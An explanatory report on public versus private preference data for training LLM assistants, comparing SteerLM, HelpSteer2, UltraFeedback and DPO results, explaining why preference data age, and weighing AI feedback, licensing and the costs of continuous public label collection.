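In a 2023 experiment comparing finished assistants, Wang and colleagues trained a SteerLM model from Llama 2 70B on public data from OpenAssistant and HelpSteer. Meta had trained Llama 2 70B Chat from the same base model, using 27,540 private examples for supervised fine-tuning and its 1.4 million private comparisons.

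SteerLM scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, and Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86. Twelve volunteers with computing backgrounds also ranked the models' answers to 80 prompts, three volunteers per prompt, and SteerLM beat Llama 2 Chat in 57.5% of comparisons. If all 240 judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 51% to 64%, but the real uncertainty is larger because the same people and prompts appear repeatedly.

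A third model, trained with ordinary RLHF on HH-RLHF, had a 50.8% win rate against Llama 2 Chat in the volunteers' judgement, so SteerLM wasn't the only way to match Meta's model with public data.

These results don't show that the public preference data were better. The training methods differed, and GPT-4 graded MT-Bench. Meta had also trained its assistant for safety, which these tests don't reward. And Meta's preference data weren't purely private, since it trained its reward models on public comparisons too.

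The examples used for supervised fine-tuning may have mattered most. Wang and colleagues showed how much these examples can matter when they trained Llama 3 70B for the HelpSteer2 paper. They replaced OpenAssistant's conversations with Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations that is about 93% synthetic. The MT-Bench scores below aren't comparable with those from 2023.

| Model based on Llama 3 70B | MT-Bench | ArenaHard |
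|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on OpenAssistant | 6.75 | 9.8 |
| SteerLM on OpenAssistant | 7.44 | 19.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Daring Anteater | 7.96 | 39.6 |
| SteerLM 2.0 on Daring Anteater | 8.28 | 39.1 |
| DPO, best version on ArenaHard | 8.09 | 42.5 |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 41.1 |

Changing the fine-tuning examples raised the MT-Bench score by 1.21 points, whereas the best use of preference data afterwards added 0.32. On ArenaHard, the gains were 29.8 and 2.9 points. The new set of examples was nearly twice as large, so its quality doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, comparing two assistants is a poor way to judge their preference data if their fine-tuning examples differ.

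The preference data helped more when the examples were weaker. Labels from the HelpSteer2 reward model raised the MT-Bench score by 0.69 points with OpenAssistant's conversations, which vary in quality.

Wang and colleagues write that on each measure, at least one of their models matched or beat Llama 3 70B Instruct, with about 1% as much data. No single model did so on every measure. The 1% figure also excludes the data used to train Nemotron-4 340B, a much larger NVIDIA model that generated most of the synthetic conversations.

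### Why preference data age

A model learns little from a comparison between two responses once it has stopped making the mistake that separated them. Modern assistants almost always write coherently, for example, so they gain little from thousands of old labels that prefer a coherent answer to an incoherent one.

Labels on a model's own responses cover the mistakes it still makes. Suppose a new assistant invents a source in 10% of its responses. Among 1,000 pairs of these responses, about 180 will have an invented source in exactly one of the two (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18). If annotators check the sources, their labels on these pairs can be used to train the model not to invent them. An older dataset of any size will have no such pairs if the models that generated its responses never cited sources.

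Meta found that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant starts to write responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest version of the assistant before each new round of training.

For Llama 3, Meta trained reward models on all the comparisons it had but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because DPO trains directly on the recorded responses, whereas a reward model can still use old pairs to learn what people generally like.

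New labels also become harder to collect. As Llama 2 improved, annotators rated a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure", and reward models are less accurate on such pairs too. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where one response was significantly better, 67.5% where it was better, 60.9% where it was slightly better and 54.7% where the difference was negligible.

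Suppose these four groups at first make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pairs, and later 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The reward model's overall accuracy falls from about 70% to 62%, even if its accuracy within each group stays the same. A developer who sees only the overall figure might think the reward model is getting worse.

Developers can still reuse the prompts in an older public dataset, or train a reward model on its labels and use it to score new responses. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2. Their language model then wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers ran DPO again on these pairs. This raised the MT-Bench score only from 8.04 to 8.09 and the ArenaHard score from 41.8 to 42.5, a gain well within ArenaHard's margin of error.

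### AI feedback as a substitute for human labels

AI feedback makes it much cheaper to keep preference data up to date, because a language model can judge new responses as soon as an assistant writes them. The best-known public example is UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models drawn from a varied pool. GPT-4 scored every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

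Later datasets are larger. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with roughly a million preferences generated by PairRM, a specialised ranking model.

Licences are a problem for some of this data. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues questioned whether data labelled by GPT-4 can truly be open. The terms apply most clearly to whoever used the service, and less certainly to someone who only downloads the labels. That uncertainty may be enough for a company to avoid such labels. The licences for HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and the first two HelpSteer datasets all allow commercial use. Developers can also avoid the problem by using an open model as the judge, if its licence permits this.

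Early tests showed clear differences between AI judges and people. GPT-4 agreed with Meta's annotators on only 58.6% of helpfulness comparisons, although many of these were close calls. On RewardBench in 2024, a version of GPT-4 scored 85.9, while the reward model trained on HelpSteer2's human ratings scored 88.8. On the Chat-Hard category, they scored 74.3 and 80.3, respectively. The AI judges in both tests are now long out of date.

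AI labels can nevertheless train strong reward models. ArmoRM, whose training data included labels from GPT-4, scored 90.8 on the same four categories with a base model about a ninth the size of the HelpSteer2 reward model's. The HelpSteer2 model still scored higher on Chat-Hard, 80.3 to 76.8.

Djuhera and colleagues trained assistants directly with DPO on five public datasets, using identical settings, and got a different ranking. The table gives average scores over 14 tests, mainly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

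| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

UltraFeedback, which relies on AI labels, beat NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer data on all eight models in the study, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. TuluDPO, which also relies on AI labels and overlaps heavily with UltraFeedback, did even better.

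This comparison doesn't show that AI labels are more accurate than human ones. HelpSteer is much smaller than the other datasets, and many of its pairs contain two responses of almost equal quality, which give DPO little to learn from. About 35% of its prompts were rated average or worse, compared with less than 25% for the others. Most of the 14 tests also have right answers, so they don't measure which assistant people would prefer to talk to.

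A fair test would have people and a language model label the same pairs of responses, then train one model on each set of labels. It would need to measure both how often each model answers correctly and how often people who didn't do the labelling prefer its answers.

Since 2025, developers have increasingly combined human and AI labels. For Skywork-Reward-V2, people verified a limited number of labels, and language models used these as a guide to judge millions more pairs. The reward models were trained on 26 million pairs. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, labeled entirely by people, has only about 40,000 pairs, but reward models trained on it scored about 10 points higher than earlier ones on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

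Some recent open models were trained partly on preference pairs that no person or model had judged. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, had a large Qwen model write the chosen responses and a very small one write the rejected responses. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, which is usually safe for a mathematics problem. But for a question about caring for an elderly parent, this assumption makes the larger model's outlook the standard for a good answer.

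### Can public collection keep up?

A dataset released once will age, so some researchers want public feedback to be collected continuously. *The Future of Open Human Feedback*, by Don-Yehiya and others, proposes a shared system in which people give feedback while using open models. Developers would use this feedback to improve specialised models, and better models would give people a reason to keep contributing. Chalkidis finds this more promising than plans that leave deliberation about values to AI, but it is unclear who would govern the system and how to keep companies from taking control of it.

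Keeping such a project going is hard. OpenAssistant and FeeL both stalled, though compar:IA has lasted longer with public money.

Arena shows that new models can attract unpaid voters. By January 2024, more than 90,000 people had voted, and Chiang and colleagues report 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day, with spikes when new models appeared. That was 7,000 to 14,000 votes a week across more than 50 models, whereas Meta collected an average of about 100,000 comparisons a week for Llama 2 alone. Arena is far larger now but releases only a fraction of its data.

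A smaller public project could keep its prompts and regularly replace the responses with new ones from current open models. At the 2026 price of a dollar or more per judgement, three labels for each of 10,000 new pairs would cost at least $30,000. Quality control would raise the cost. NVIDIA, for example, discarded about half of its annotations for HelpSteer2. A university or public agency could probably afford this every year, but could not afford to collect as many labels as Meta does each week.

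Companies' private data will probably stay ahead of public data. Only companies can collect labels on their own unreleased models. They can also learn from millions of users and pay experts in many fields. Where licences allow, they can add public datasets to their private ones, as Meta did, so new public releases help them too. More data would probably have helped even Meta, whose reward models were still improving when it stopped at 1.4 million comparisons.

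The size of companies' lead is much less certain. HelpSteer2 beat far larger datasets on RewardBench, and the filtered UltraMix did better than the larger TuluDPO. Small teams can also use AI feedback to label their own models' responses cheaply. Companies' data may have the same faults as public data, such as a preference for long answers or for agreement with the user. More labels from the same kinds of users and workers wouldn't remove those faults, and outsiders can't check the private data for them.
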